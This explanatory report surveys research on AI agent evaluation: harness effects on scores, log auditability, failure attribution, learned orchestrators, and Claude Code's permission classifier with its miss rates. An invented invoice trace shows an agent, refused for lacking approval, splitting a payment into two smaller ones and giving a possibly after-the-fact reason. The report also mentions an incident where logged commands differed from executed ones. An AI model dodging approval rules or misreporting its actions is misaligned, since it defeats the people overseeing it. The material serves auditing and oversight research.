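- Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found gaps of 0 to 8 percentage points between harnesses running the same model. Only the largest gap was clearly different from zero.
- *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a November benchmark on organizing scattered information, tested nine models. Their averages covered a range of 27.2 points, while the average effects of the harnesses ran from −0.7 to +0.6. The largest gap for a single model was 5.3 points, for Claude Haiku 4.5.
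- *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) combined results from many benchmarks and estimated that the range of model effects was 5.2 times the range of harness effects. Its regression adds a model effect to a harness effect, so any interaction between them ends up in the unexplained remainder.

Harnesses with similar accuracy can still use very different numbers of tokens. Vats and Golev found up to a 40-fold difference per solved task. Each harness also had its own pattern of failure, which appeared with both models in the study. For example, OpenCode tended to idle until time ran out, while OpenHands often failed at verification or reached its turn limit. It is reasonable to credit the harness with a pattern that recurs with different models, even if its effect on the score is too small to measure.

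METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested whether its own simple harnesses were holding models back. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), published in February, compared two pairs of harnesses:

- Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, METR's version of the basic agent loop. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code came out ahead 50.7% of the time, which is practically a tie.
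- GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a METR harness in which extra model calls propose and rate several actions before each step. Codex came out ahead 14.5% of the time, so Triframe may have been slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

METR checked whether the commercial products had run out of tokens. Quadrupling the token limit for Opus in Claude Code barely changed the preliminary result. Both products may have been at a disadvantage because METR's tasks run without a user, while people normally use the products interactively. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more work, though no user was there to reply. The result applies to unattended work with two models that newer ones have since overtaken.

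These findings are compatible with the large gaps reported in the position paper. Replacing a bare or unsuitable harness can help a lot, while switching between mature harnesses often does little for accuracy. How much the harness matters therefore depends on which models, harnesses and tasks are being compared.

### Why interaction prevents a clean division of credit

Even with perfect measurements, interaction would make the division of credit partly arbitrary. Four MedWeb scores from MedicalHarness show why.

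| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.42 | 0.47 |

Suppose a hospital replaces GPT-OSS in Codex with Qwen3.6 in Claude Code, and the score rises from 0.00 to 0.47. If the hospital changes the model first, the model adds 0.42 and the harness then adds 0.05. If it changes the harness first, the harness adds 0.26 and the model then adds 0.21. Both calculations are correct, but the harness's contribution is about five times as large when the harness is changed first.

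The hospital could average each component's credit over the two orders, which game theory calls the Shapley value. This would credit the model with 0.315 and the harness with 0.155. But no single replacement in the table changes the score by either amount, so these figures would not help the hospital predict the effect of its next upgrade. If the effects of the model and the harness did not interact, each would receive the same credit in either order.

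The interaction between model and harness probably arose here because GPT-OSS could barely start its tasks in Codex. It used an average of 0.10 million tokens per episode in Codex, compared with 4.09 million in Claude Code. Qwen3.6 worked in both, so it had less to gain from switching to Claude Code. In other cases, an interaction may arise because a developer trained the model in a particular harness.

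It would still be useful if a given model and harness always suited each other. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, tested this in October with four harnesses, several models and six benchmarks, for a total of 52,168 runs. Alongside task scores, they measured how often each pair finished normally and handed over something the grader could read, whether or not it was correct. They then calculated the interaction in this completion rate:

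$$\Delta_{m,h} = v_{m,h} - v_{m,\cdot} - v_{\cdot,h} + v_{\cdot,\cdot}$$

Here $v_{m,h}$ is the pair's completion rate, and a dot marks an average over models or harnesses. The expression is $\gamma_{mh}$ computed from completion rates instead of scores. Its sign changed between benchmarks, so a pair could finish more often than expected on one benchmark and less often on another. Even with the same model, the harness that completed the most runs was sometimes not the one that solved the most tasks.

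OpenCode ranked first across the models in this study, although it was the worst harness for Opus on SWE-Bench Mobile. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models and tasks differed, but a buyer who had read only one could easily choose the wrong harness.

### What a common harness can measure

Many benchmarks try to avoid the problem by running every model in the same harness. For two models, 1 and 2, in harness $h$, the difference in average score is

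$$\bar{y}_{1h} - \bar{y}_{2h} = (\alpha_1 - \alpha_2) + (\gamma_{1h} - \gamma_{2h}) + \text{noise}.$$

The harness effect $\beta_h$ cancels because it raises or lowers both scores equally. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) uses this cancellation to separate the errors that affect a ranking of models from those that don't. But the interaction terms remain. In the invented case, both model effects are zero, so A's entire lead in X comes from the interaction terms. Running more tasks in X would reduce the noise and make the lead look more certain, but it would not reveal that B leads in Y.

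Testing models in a common harness therefore gives a fair comparison of how well they do in that harness on those tasks. This may be all a company needs if it has already built its product around that harness. The test cannot show which model would do best in a harness that suits it. For its main results, METR ran Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 in different harnesses, and preliminary tests suggested that each model did better in the one METR had used for it. Choosing a harness for each model comes closer to measuring its best performance, but the result then also depends on how hard the evaluators looked for a suitable harness.

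A common harness can also handle so much of a task that scores barely depend on the model. ComtradeBench, by Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, tests how well agents collect data from a simulated service that returns errors and duplicate records. Its standard harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates, fetched every page and submitted the result. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100 with this harness, and a script that used no language model scored 96.8.

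The researchers then ran seven models on one of the tasks, first in the standard harness and then in a slim one that left all these jobs to the model. In the standard harness, the models submitted identical data and all scored perfectly for accuracy. In the slim harness, four still scored perfectly, but GPT-4o scored 0.40 and GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B scored zero, so the scores in the standard harness measured almost nothing about the models.

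The slim harness has its own bias, because it also tests whether a model can write out a long list of records in the right format. With an intermediate harness that handled this step, Llama retrieved about 83% of the records. Its score of zero with the slim harness therefore doesn't mean it couldn't cope with the faulty service. A benchmark's designers have to decide which tasks are part of the skill they want to measure, and leave those tasks to the model.

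Researchers can vary both the model and the harness, as MedicalHarness does, instead of using a common harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* recommends testing at least two models in at least two substantially different harnesses, with everything else held constant. It also recommends reporting how often the leading model changes between harnesses, because the size of the interaction does not show this. If model A in the invented case scored 0.90 in X and 0.70 in Y, the interaction would be the same size as before, but A would lead in both.

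Such experiments are expensive, and most published scores will continue to come from a single model-harness pair. To compare these scores, readers need to know, at minimum, which harness produced each one. When two models run in the same harness, the difference between their scores reflects only model effects, model-harness interaction and noise. When the harnesses differ, it also reflects the difference between them, and readers can't tell whether this is the case unless the harnesses are disclosed. Even with disclosure, readers still lack the scores for each model in the other's harness.

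For deployment, the position paper accepts the objection that separating the model from the harness serves no practical purpose because people use whole agents. A customer who buys a finished agent can simply compare model-harness pairs. The separation matters when someone reads the score as a ranking of models or plans to use the model in a different harness. It also matters for safety evaluations because, according to Gertler and colleagues, OpenAI found that measured unsafe behaviour also changed greatly with the harness.

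## Does the log of a run explain what the agent did?

Researchers can use experiments over many runs to attribute part of an average score to the model or the harness. When a single run goes wrong, the people investigating it usually have only its log. The log can show what the agent did without showing which component caused it or why the agent did that instead of something else.

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its bills, with a rule that a person must approve any invoice over $1,000 before payment. A reviewer later finds this invented trace:

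| Step | Entry in the log |
|---|---|
| 1 | Request to pay the Norden invoice |
| 2 | `read_invoice("norden-0417.pdf")` returns a total of $1,840 |
| 3 | `pay(1840)` returns "refused: approval required" |
| 4 | `pay(920)` returns "paid" |
| 5 | `pay(920)` returns "paid" |
| 6 | Final message, stating that the agent paid in two instalments because the supplier accepts them |

The log shows two payments, but not whether the model chose to split the amount or a retry routine in the harness did it. The final message gives a reason, but the model may have produced that reason only after the payments.

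### Five conditions for an audit

In April, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out what an auditor needs in order to reach a defensible verdict. They write the verdict as

$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma),$$

where $s$ is the action under audit, $c$ is its context, $\nu$ is the finding (compliance or violation), $r$ is the responsible component or chain of components, and $\sigma$ is the record's protection against tampering. Each element has its own condition. The table applies all five to the payment log, assuming that the log is an ordinary text file.

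| Condition | Auditor's question | In the payment log |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Partly met: the amounts and results are there, but not the receiving account |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Not met: no entry shows whether anyone received an approval request after the refusal |
| Policy checkability | Does the record settle whether the agent complied? | Not met: the log has no field for approvals |
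| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | Not met: the model or a retry routine could have issued steps 4 and 5 |
| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Not met: anyone with access to the file could change it unnoticed |

A longer log would not necessarily help. Nian and colleagues prove that if any field an auditor needs to check a policy is missing from every relevant step, the result is undecidable. Checking the company's rule requires the invoice total, the time of payment and any approval. Since the log has no approval field, recording another thousand events of the same kind would not settle whether the agent broke the rule. The proof is simple, but it means that developers have to choose which fields to log before they know what an auditor will ask. It also applies only to rules that a machine can check, so it does not cover a rule to pay only "reasonable"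 invoices.

Missing entries are ambiguous too. If the log shows no approval request after step 3, nobody may have made one, or the harness may have failed to record it. Explicit markers for the start and end of each phase might resolve this ambiguity, but Nian and colleagues treat it as an open problem. An auditor would also need a record of settings like the one Gertler and colleagues propose, in case someone changed the approval limit between steps 3 and 4. In a vulnerability they cite, text from users could trigger database operations in Cursor with the agent's authority. A harness record would have shown which controls were active, though it would not have prevented this.

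Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of evidence integrity. At the lowest, anyone can alter an entry without detection. The second is an append-only log, which prevents deletion and reordering. The third is a hash-chained log, where each entry also depends mathematically on the one before, so changing one breaks the links that follow. At the fourth, digital signatures let a third party check the record without trusting the system that produced it. In their tests, checking actions before execution and writing tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, so speed is not a strong objection to better logs.

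A log entry can be false even if it is signed. In OpenAI's July incident, which METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers, some recorded commands differed from the ones that were executed. It is therefore safest for the software that executes an action to create the record, where the agent cannot alter it.

Even with a log that met all five conditions, an investigator could not fully answer the questions about cause and reason. Responsibility attribution recovers a chain, such as from user to agent to tool to outside service. To find out whether the retry routine caused the split payment, the investigator also needs to know what would have happened without the routine.

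### A monitor for changes in the rules

A harness can make some causes easier to find by assigning a decision to a separate component that records when it acts. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) tested such a component in April with a task from developmental psychology. The agent places objects on a machine and must work out which ones activate it, and whether any one is enough or all are needed. In the main version, the rule changes without warning after a few successful activations. For example, objects A and B together might activate the machine at first, and later only C, D and E together.

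Three agents attempted the task, all with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the acting model. The base agent had only a task description. The second also had a context graph, which lays out four phases, from testing single objects to verifying the answer. The harness includes the graph in every prompt and accepts only permitted moves between phases. The third agent had the graph and four monitors, one of which checks for a change in the rule.

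After at least ten steps, the harness sends this monitor's prompt to a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, along with the last five messages, the current phase and a summary of the exploration. Haiku's task is to judge whether a rule worked for several trials and then stopped working, and it returns a score from 0 to 10. If the score is at least 6, the harness adds a phase for investigating the change, inserts a notice into Sonnet's context, and logs the event with its step and score.

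The table gives the results of 50 runs per agent in the hardest version, calculated from the published rates.

| Outcome | Base | Graph | Graph and monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer before the rule changed | 13 | 3 | 4 |
| Wrong answer, with no activation under the new rule | 7 | 14 | 3 |
| At least one activation under the new rule, correct answer | 22 | 31 | 41 |
| At least one activation under the new rule, wrong answer | 8 | 2 | 2 |
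| All correct answers | 35 | 34 | 45 |

Among runs with an activation under the new rule, the graph raised accuracy from 73.3% to 93.9%, and the monitors raised it only to 95.3%. The monitors mainly reduced the number of runs in which the agent answered too early, from 14 to 3. Alderete and colleagues conclude that the graph improves reasoning about the new rule, while the monitors keep the agent exploring long enough to use it. The evidence for the monitors is stronger because it comes from all 50 runs. The accuracy figures come from different subsets of runs, and the graph affects which runs each subset includes.

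Across five datasets, the monitor fired in every run in which the monitored agent adapted to the new rule, and between 90.5% and 100% of its firings led to a correct answer. Alderete and colleagues call the firing a necessary condition for adaptation, but this can be true only of the monitored agent, because the agent with only the graph succeeded in 31 of 33 comparable runs.

They note that the base agent adapted in 73.3% of such runs without a monitor, and they claim only that the critical event is now "discrete, locatable, and auditable", not that they have made an opaque system transparent. The timestamp shows when Haiku's score reached the threshold, though Sonnet may have abandoned the old rule several steps earlier. An auditor can read the threshold in the code, but not the reason for a particular score, because the score depends on Haiku's weights.

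A monitor can also detect a problem correctly without improving the agent's answers. In another version, the correct objects activated the machine only 70% of the time. The monitor for randomness fired in 77% of runs, but the monitored agent answered correctly in 73.3% of runs, compared with 76.7% for the base agent. A log entry showing that a component detected a problem therefore does not show that the component changed the result.

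### Testing what a module contributes

A tester can check whether a module affects a system's output by changing the value the module returns. Suppose the module takes an input $x$ and returns a value $z$, which the rest of the system uses to produce an output $y$. The tester replaces $z$ with a different value, keeps everything else fixed and checks whether $y$ changes. If $y$ never changes, $z$ has no effect on $y$ for the tested inputs.

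If $y$ changes, the tester still has to check that $z$ depends on what the module's name implies. A "risk assessor" that always returns 0.7 might control which payments go ahead without assessing risk. The tester can detect this by varying the content of $x$. When a language model produces $y$, it can vary even with identical inputs, so the tester has to repeat the runs and compare how often each outcome occurs.

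In *Real Computation or Merely Naming?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of test on an open-source agent whose documentation advertises 25 "cognitive" modules, with names such as "theory of mind" and "causal reasoning". They first traced each module's result through the code. In 18 modules, the result never reached any output. Four others added only decoration, such as a text prefix, or unused metadata. Two discarded real calculations or reported mock successes, and one computed seven results that its final model call did not use. None of the 25 modules affected control flow.

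Chen and colleagues then intervened on 11 of these modules and on one in a second system, after writing down 61 criteria for the results. The tests confirmed 53 criteria and contradicted five. Two results were partial and one was ambiguous. Some of the tests show how little a module's name can reveal:

- The "global workspace" should select among competing contents and broadcast the winner. It gave the same "consciousness score", 0.3867, for 200 different contents.
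- The "hemisphere coordinator" returned the same balance for five different settings, and its broadcast function was empty.
- The "holographic memory" found synonyms no better than chance. But it reset the random number generator that the whole program shares, which changed the random choices of other modules.

A log of function calls would be misleading here. It could show the hemisphere coordinator running normally even though it contributed nothing. A reader might rule out the memory module because nothing uses its result, and so miss its effect on the rest of the program. In the second system, a statistical check worked when the researchers ran it directly, but the live program couldn't use it because a table entry was missing.

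The researchers also repaired two modules to confirm that their tests could distinguish a broken connection from a missing mechanism. The planner originally solved one of 36 test tasks. It solved 23 after a first round of repairs and all 36 after a second. The researchers wrote these tasks, so the result shows that the repair worked but not that the planner is better than others.

The audit shows that a module with an impressive name may not do what the name suggests, but not how common this is, because the main system was not part of a random sample. The findings for the 14 modules without interventions depend on language-model agents reading the code. Nobody measured how reliable those agents were, although others can use the published line numbers to check the findings.

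The rule-change monitor does much better by this standard, because adding the monitors changed how often the agent stopped too early. A stricter test would insert the same notice at random steps. If the random notices worked equally well, the benefit would come from interrupting the agent, not from detecting a rule change.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

Intervening on a module shows what it contributes in general. To repair a particular failure, developers also want to know at which step the run went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If $\tau^{(i)}$ is the run with step $i$ corrected, the decisive step is

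$$i^* = \min\{\, i : \tau^{(i)} \text{ succeeds} \,\}.$$

The Who&When dataset contains failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together. In 2025, the best methods identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2%.

Accuracy has improved considerably since then. In October, Zheng, Wu and colleagues asked newer models to find the decisive step in Who&When transcripts (*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, 2026). Other researchers have built methods specifically for this task. *FALAT* (2026) searches along the dependencies between steps. DuoTrace (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026) learns what successful runs look like, then passes the most unusual fifth of the steps and their neighbours to a judge model.

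| Method | Decisive step found, short runs | Decisive step found, long runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 52% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | 46% | 39% |
| FALAT, best configuration | 46% | 29% |
| DuoTrace with CORRECT, a judging method | 59% | 31% |

The short runs average 9 steps and the long ones 29, so these methods do much better than random guessing, but they are still wrong about most long runs. Small differences between rows mean little, because the studies used different numbers of test runs. The 39% for Opus 4.8 appears to be 11 correct answers out of 28, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24% to 58%. Newer models have overtaken both models in the table.

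An approximate location might still save a developer time. FALAT comes within five steps of the decisive error in up to 53% of long runs. But checking five steps on either side of its guess can mean reading 11 steps, more than a third of an average long run.

Some of the errors may reflect disagreement about what "cause" means. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) presents a benchmark, TraceElephant, that also takes account of whether the system could have recovered. Suppose an agent misreads an invoice at step 2, and a checker meant to catch such mistakes approves the reading at step 6. In Who&When, the decisive error is step 2, because correcting it would have prevented the failure. In TraceElephant it is step 6, where the system missed its chance to recover, though a developer could reasonably repair either step.

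TraceElephant's expert annotators did not always agree, even with written guidelines. Their first-round agreement was 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement. They then settled uncertain cases together.

The content of the log also makes a large difference. TraceElephant contains 220 failures from three systems, with the full input to each model call. The table shows how well a judge agent did with different amounts of information.

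| Available information | Component found | Step found |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs, inputs and system details | 66% | 30% |
| The same, plus the ability to re-run the system | 67% | 33% |

Recording the model's inputs may therefore be one of the easiest ways for a developer to improve diagnosis. A session log alone may not be enough, since the model may have received only part of it. Missing information also made different faults look alike in Anthropic's shared containers.

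Judges can do better on broader questions, especially if they can run code. *Verifying the Verifiers* tested judges that decide, among other things, whether the agent or a defective task caused a failure. The best one could run code in a sandbox and came close to human agreement, with a κ of 0.833 (κ measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Weaker judges too often blamed the task and made up plausible defences of the agent. METR had a similar problem when it used AI to analyse the July incident. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called this analysis "very credulous" because the agents' own reasoning often swayed it.

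Zheng and colleagues also tested whether judge models encode information that is missing from their answers. They trained simple classifiers (linear probes) on the internal activations of seven small open models as these models processed transcripts of failed runs. On short runs, the probes found the decisive step in 37–48% of cases, while the models' answers were correct in 11–24%, even with the best prompt for each model. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models encode more about the decisive step than their answers show.

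However, the probes were trained on labelled failures and the prompted models were not, which may explain part of the gap. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), another October study, found that raw hidden states separate root-cause steps from other steps only to a limited extent. These results are compatible, since even the best probe was wrong about more than half of the short runs. The activations also come from a model that reads the transcript afterwards, so they can help locate a failure but are not evidence of the acting model's reasons.

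### From the visible history to the reason

An investigator can also trace an action to earlier entries in the log, even if the run succeeded. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) show in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* that the right entry depends on what the investigator asks about the action. In the payment log, the figure of $920 comes from the invoice total at step 2, but the decision to make smaller payments probably comes from the refusal at step 3. A single list of "important" entries would include both without showing which one explains the amount and which explains the decision.

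Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,396 such questions, covering the policy behind an action, the origin of its arguments, the spread of errors and unsafe behaviour. Their system uses three small open models to rank the earlier entries and another model to choose a source when the three disagree. The system found the correct source in 64.5% of cases, compared with 60.4% for the strongest large model they tested, and it doesn't need access to the model that acted. They state that the result shows the visible basis of an action, not the acting model's internal computation.

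The agent's own explanation doesn't close this gap. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) warns that a fluent explanation need not reflect the process that produced an action. The study it cites for this is from 2022, so it is weak evidence of how often current models give unfaithful explanations. But the problem applies to the payment log regardless of the model's age, because the final message could be the same whether the supplier's acceptance of instalments influenced the payments or the model only mentioned it afterwards.

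An investigator can test the stated reason with an intervention. If the invoice contains a sentence that allows instalments, the investigator could delete it, replay the run many times from step 3, and count how often the agent splits the payment. If the rate stays the same, the agent did not need the sentence to act as it did. If the rate falls, the sentence probably affected the choice, although the agent may have had other reasons.

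Such a test requires the exact model version, the harness settings and the full input at step 3. It also needs a simulated payment tool, so that the replay doesn't send the supplier another payment. Encrypted reasoning records would limit what the investigator could read, but might not prevent the replay.

### Explaining the parts and explaining the whole

Zhu and colleagues argued in January that even a good explanation of every component would not explain why an agent failed. The explanations are hard to combine. For example, a map of important pixels and a list of tool calls have no common scale for comparing a visual mistake with a poor choice of tool. Errors also spread, so a perception mistake at step $t$ may affect reasoning at $t+2$ and tool selection at $t+4$, then cause a visible failure at $t+7$. In a busy service, many runs overlap, and investigators may have to separate thousands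 of events from different users.

They make a related objection to Shapley values. An agent without perception or tool execution often doesn't work at all, so many of the combinations the method compares are meaningless. This is a good objection to removing parts, but it doesn't apply when researchers replace one working part with another. In the MedWeb example, all four combinations of model and harness produced a score.

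Zhu and colleagues report no experiments of their own, but the cases above provide some evidence. The 25-module audit supports them in one respect. The planner contained a real search algorithm, and someone who studied only that algorithm could have explained it correctly but left out how the parts were connected, without noticing the faults that kept the planner from solving most of its tasks.

The rule-change experiment is less favourable to Alderete and colleagues' argument. The graph improved accuracy after a rule change but reduced the total number of correct answers from 35 to 34. With the graph, the agent explored more thoroughly and triggered the change in 94% of runs, compared with 74% for the base agent, but it then often stopped too early. They found this by testing combinations of components and examining individual traces. The system's behaviour was not obvious from either component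 alone, but the components and their interaction were enough to explain it.

Results on failure attribution partly support the argument about time, because the decisive step is harder to find in long runs. But TraceElephant's judges improved from 17% to 30% when they received fuller records, so some of the difficulty comes from missing information. The evidence supports the claim that explaining the parts separately leaves out important interactions, but it doesn't establish the stronger claim that system-level failures cannot be reduced to explanations of the parts.

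None of these experiments tests overlapping runs. An investigator could separate one user's actions from another's if every event had a run identifier. But if two agents edited the same file at nearly the same time, the investigator might still be unable to tell the cause from their separate logs, and would also need a record of the file's versions and the order in which the edits reached it.

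## What can be inspected when a control component is learned?

The monitor in the rule-change experiment combined a threshold that anyone can read with a score that came from a model's weights. Many agents now leave larger decisions to learned control components, such as how to assign work, whether to approve an action or what to keep in memory. An outsider can often read the component's inputs and outputs, but not the rule that connects them.

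### Orchestrators that delegate

An orchestrator divides a task and gives the pieces to other agents. In AOrchestra, which Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, introduced in February, the orchestrator never acts on the environment itself. It has only two actions:

$$\text{Delegate}(I, C, T, M) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{Finish}(y)$$

Delegating creates a sub-agent with an instruction $I$, selected context $C$, a set of tools $T$ and a model $M$. The sub-agent receives only $I$ and $C$, can use only the tools in $T$, and returns a summary of its results with any files or error messages. Finishing submits the answer $y$.

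In one published run, the orchestrator was asked how many of the twelve zodiac animals in a 2015 museum exhibition have a visible hand. The question comes from GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step research questions. In its first delegation, the orchestrator suggested catalogue numbers that turned out to belong to unrelated works, and it ruled them out in the context of the second delegation. The fifth sub-agent ran out of time but reported that the snake's hands were hidden in its sleeves, and the orchestrator included this in the sixth delegation. After nine delegations, it gave the correct answer, 11, at a cost of about $3.06.

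A reader can see every assignment in this run and can compare $C$ with the earlier results to find what the orchestrator left out. This is harder in a single agent whose whole history goes into every call. But the record doesn't fully explain the orchestrator's choices. The orchestrator gave 11 as the likely answer in its seventh decision but still ordered three more checks. The stated reason, that some animals might have paws instead of hands, is also model output, so it can't establish what would have made the orchestrator stop sooner.

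Ruan and colleagues tested three kinds of orchestrator, and only one had weights trained for the job:

- For the main results, they gave Gemini-3-Flash a written prompt and no further training. It solved 80% of the 165 GAIA tasks.
- They fine-tuned a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate 2,000 runs by Gemini-3-Flash. With Gemini-3-Flash still doing the delegated work, the number of solved tasks rose from 94 to 113. The average cost per task rose from $0.36 to $0.68, and the number of attempts rose by 56%.
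- They let Claude Sonnet 4.5 revise the orchestrator's prompt over five rounds, using six recorded runs in each. The number of solved tasks rose from 119 to 124, and the average cost fell from $0.70 to $0.57.

The last two orchestrators both learned from experience, one through a revised prompt and the other through fine-tuning. Only the revised prompt can be read and compared line by line with the previous version. Fine-tuning changed Qwen3-8B's weights but not the format of its delegations. A reader couldn't tell from a single delegation whether it came from the model before or after training.

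During training, *SkillOrchestra* (2026) builds a readable handbook from past runs. The handbook lists skills and estimates each agent's success rate and cost for each one. It works with different orchestrator models without retraining. The paper contrasts this with orchestrators trained by reinforcement learning, which often develop "routing collapse", where they repeatedly call one strong but expensive model. A reader can check in the handbook why a particular agent is preferred for symbolic logic. However, the orchestrator still has to judge whether the current step requires symbolic logic, and weaker models get this wrong more often. *SkillOrchestra* therefore selects a version of the handbook to suit each orchestrator.

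Parts of AOrchestra are easy to replace because a delegation has the same format whichever sub-agent receives it. On 70 command-line tasks, the system solved 34 with one type of sub-agent and 31 with another, compared with 20 and 24 for the same two agents working alone. In a separate test on 50 GAIA tasks, Ruan and colleagues changed only the context field. According to their results by difficulty, the system solved 46 tasks with selected context and 42 with either no context or the full history. The averages they report, 96%, 86% and 84%, don't quite match these counts. Selecting context seems to have helped, although a gap of four tasks is small.

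### A stopping rule trained on another component

*Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026) describes LAMaS, a system developed to reduce waiting time. It has two learned parts, an orchestrator and a controller. The orchestrator is a small network that selects a set of operations for each question, such as a direct answer, a step-by-step solution or a test of generated code. After each operation finishes, the controller decides whether to cancel those that have not started.

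The researchers trained the orchestrator first and then froze it. They ran all its selected operations on the training questions and recorded what would have happened if the system had stopped at each point. The controller learned to predict the advantage of stopping after operation $k$ instead of completing all $N$:

$$\Delta_k = R_k - R_N, \qquad R = \lambda_S \frac{S}{S_0} - \lambda_t T - \lambda_c C$$

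Here $S$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $S_0$ is the target accuracy, $T$ is the time in seconds and $C$ is the cost in dollars. The weights $\lambda$ determine how much each term counts. With $\lambda_S = 1$, a target accuracy of 0.93 and the standard time weight of 0.005, the penalty for losing a correct answer is $1/0.93 \approx 1.08$, the same as for 215 seconds of waiting. These weights therefore favor a cautious controller.

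The controller has three inputs: the share of operations completed, the share of those that agree on an answer, and a compressed numerical version of the question. An auditor with access to the network could hold the question fixed and calculate the chance of stopping for every combination of the first two inputs. The auditor would have more difficulty explaining why the system stops sooner on one question than on another, because the compression is learned. The controller makes its final decision by a random draw, so identical inputs can lead to different decisions. To reconstruct a particular decision, an auditor would need the draw as well as the probability.

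The controller can be removed without changing the orchestrator. When Shi and colleagues removed it, accuracy fell by at most 0.38 percentage points on four benchmarks, and waiting time rose by 16.5–21.1%. They also compared the controller with an ideal rule based on how each full run would have ended. The controller's decisions matched the ideal rule's 73.5% of the time on a coding benchmark and 70.8% on a professional-knowledge benchmark. No usable rule could match the ideal one, because the ideal rule depends on results that do not exist when the decision is made.

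Replacing only the orchestrator is less certain to work. When Shi and colleagues applied their method to two other systems, they retrained the controller on each system's traces, and they report no test of the old controller with a new orchestrator. The old controller would accept the new inputs without an error, but it has learned what "half the operations are complete" means for the sets its original orchestrator selects, and another orchestrator may put the most useful operations last. The interface between them would not show this dependence.

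### The permission classifier in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review replace most approval prompts with a model's decision. Neither company describes special training for this job. Each gives a general-purpose model a written policy. An outsider can read much of that policy, but reading it doesn't show how the model will apply it to a particular command.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code automatically allows tools that only read or search, and edits to files inside the project. The classifier handles the rest, including shell commands, web requests and external tools. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the version that Anthropic describes, and it works in two stages:

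1. The model receives the policy, the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, with an instruction to block if in doubt. It outputs a single token, which allows or blocks the action.
2. If the first stage blocks the action, the same model receives the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully. This second answer decides.

Anthropic removes Claude's messages and the tool results from the classifier's input, so that neither Claude's arguments nor instructions planted in a web page can influence the decision. In tests, the classifier missed more actions that went beyond the user's request when this material was included. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed fewer than with the input Anthropic chose, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

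The policy has a fixed part and three parts that users can edit: the trusted environment, the actions to block and the exceptions. A command prints the defaults, which include more than twenty blocking rules. But most allowed actions have no reasoning to inspect, because the first stage outputs only one token.

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
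|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is probably the most relevant figure for ordinary use, but it is based on about nine misses out of 52, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. Anthropic states that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

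### How carefully do people review?

Few users seem to review that carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in the company's earlier account. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate is not in itself evidence of carelessness. But users reject 39% of Claude's proposed plans, which suggests that they read plans more critically. By June, about 48% of terminal users had also created rules that allowed any shell command, or in practice nearly as much, without a prompt. Auto mode suspends these rules while it is on.

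To compare people with the classifier, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Once in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its real text, though approving it had no effect. The classifier then judged the same commands.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
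|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the classifier stopped 89%. People also became less attentive as they answered more prompts, blocking about 17% early in a session and 5% after at least 50 prompts. Requiring approval from both a person and the classifier would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone.

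A gap this large is hard to dismiss, but the study has several limits:

- The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk.
- They knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. This could have made them more careful than usual, or more willing to let the work continue.
- The commands were clearly dangerous. In real use, the harder cases depend on what the user meant, and there the classifier missed 17% even in Anthropic's own tests.
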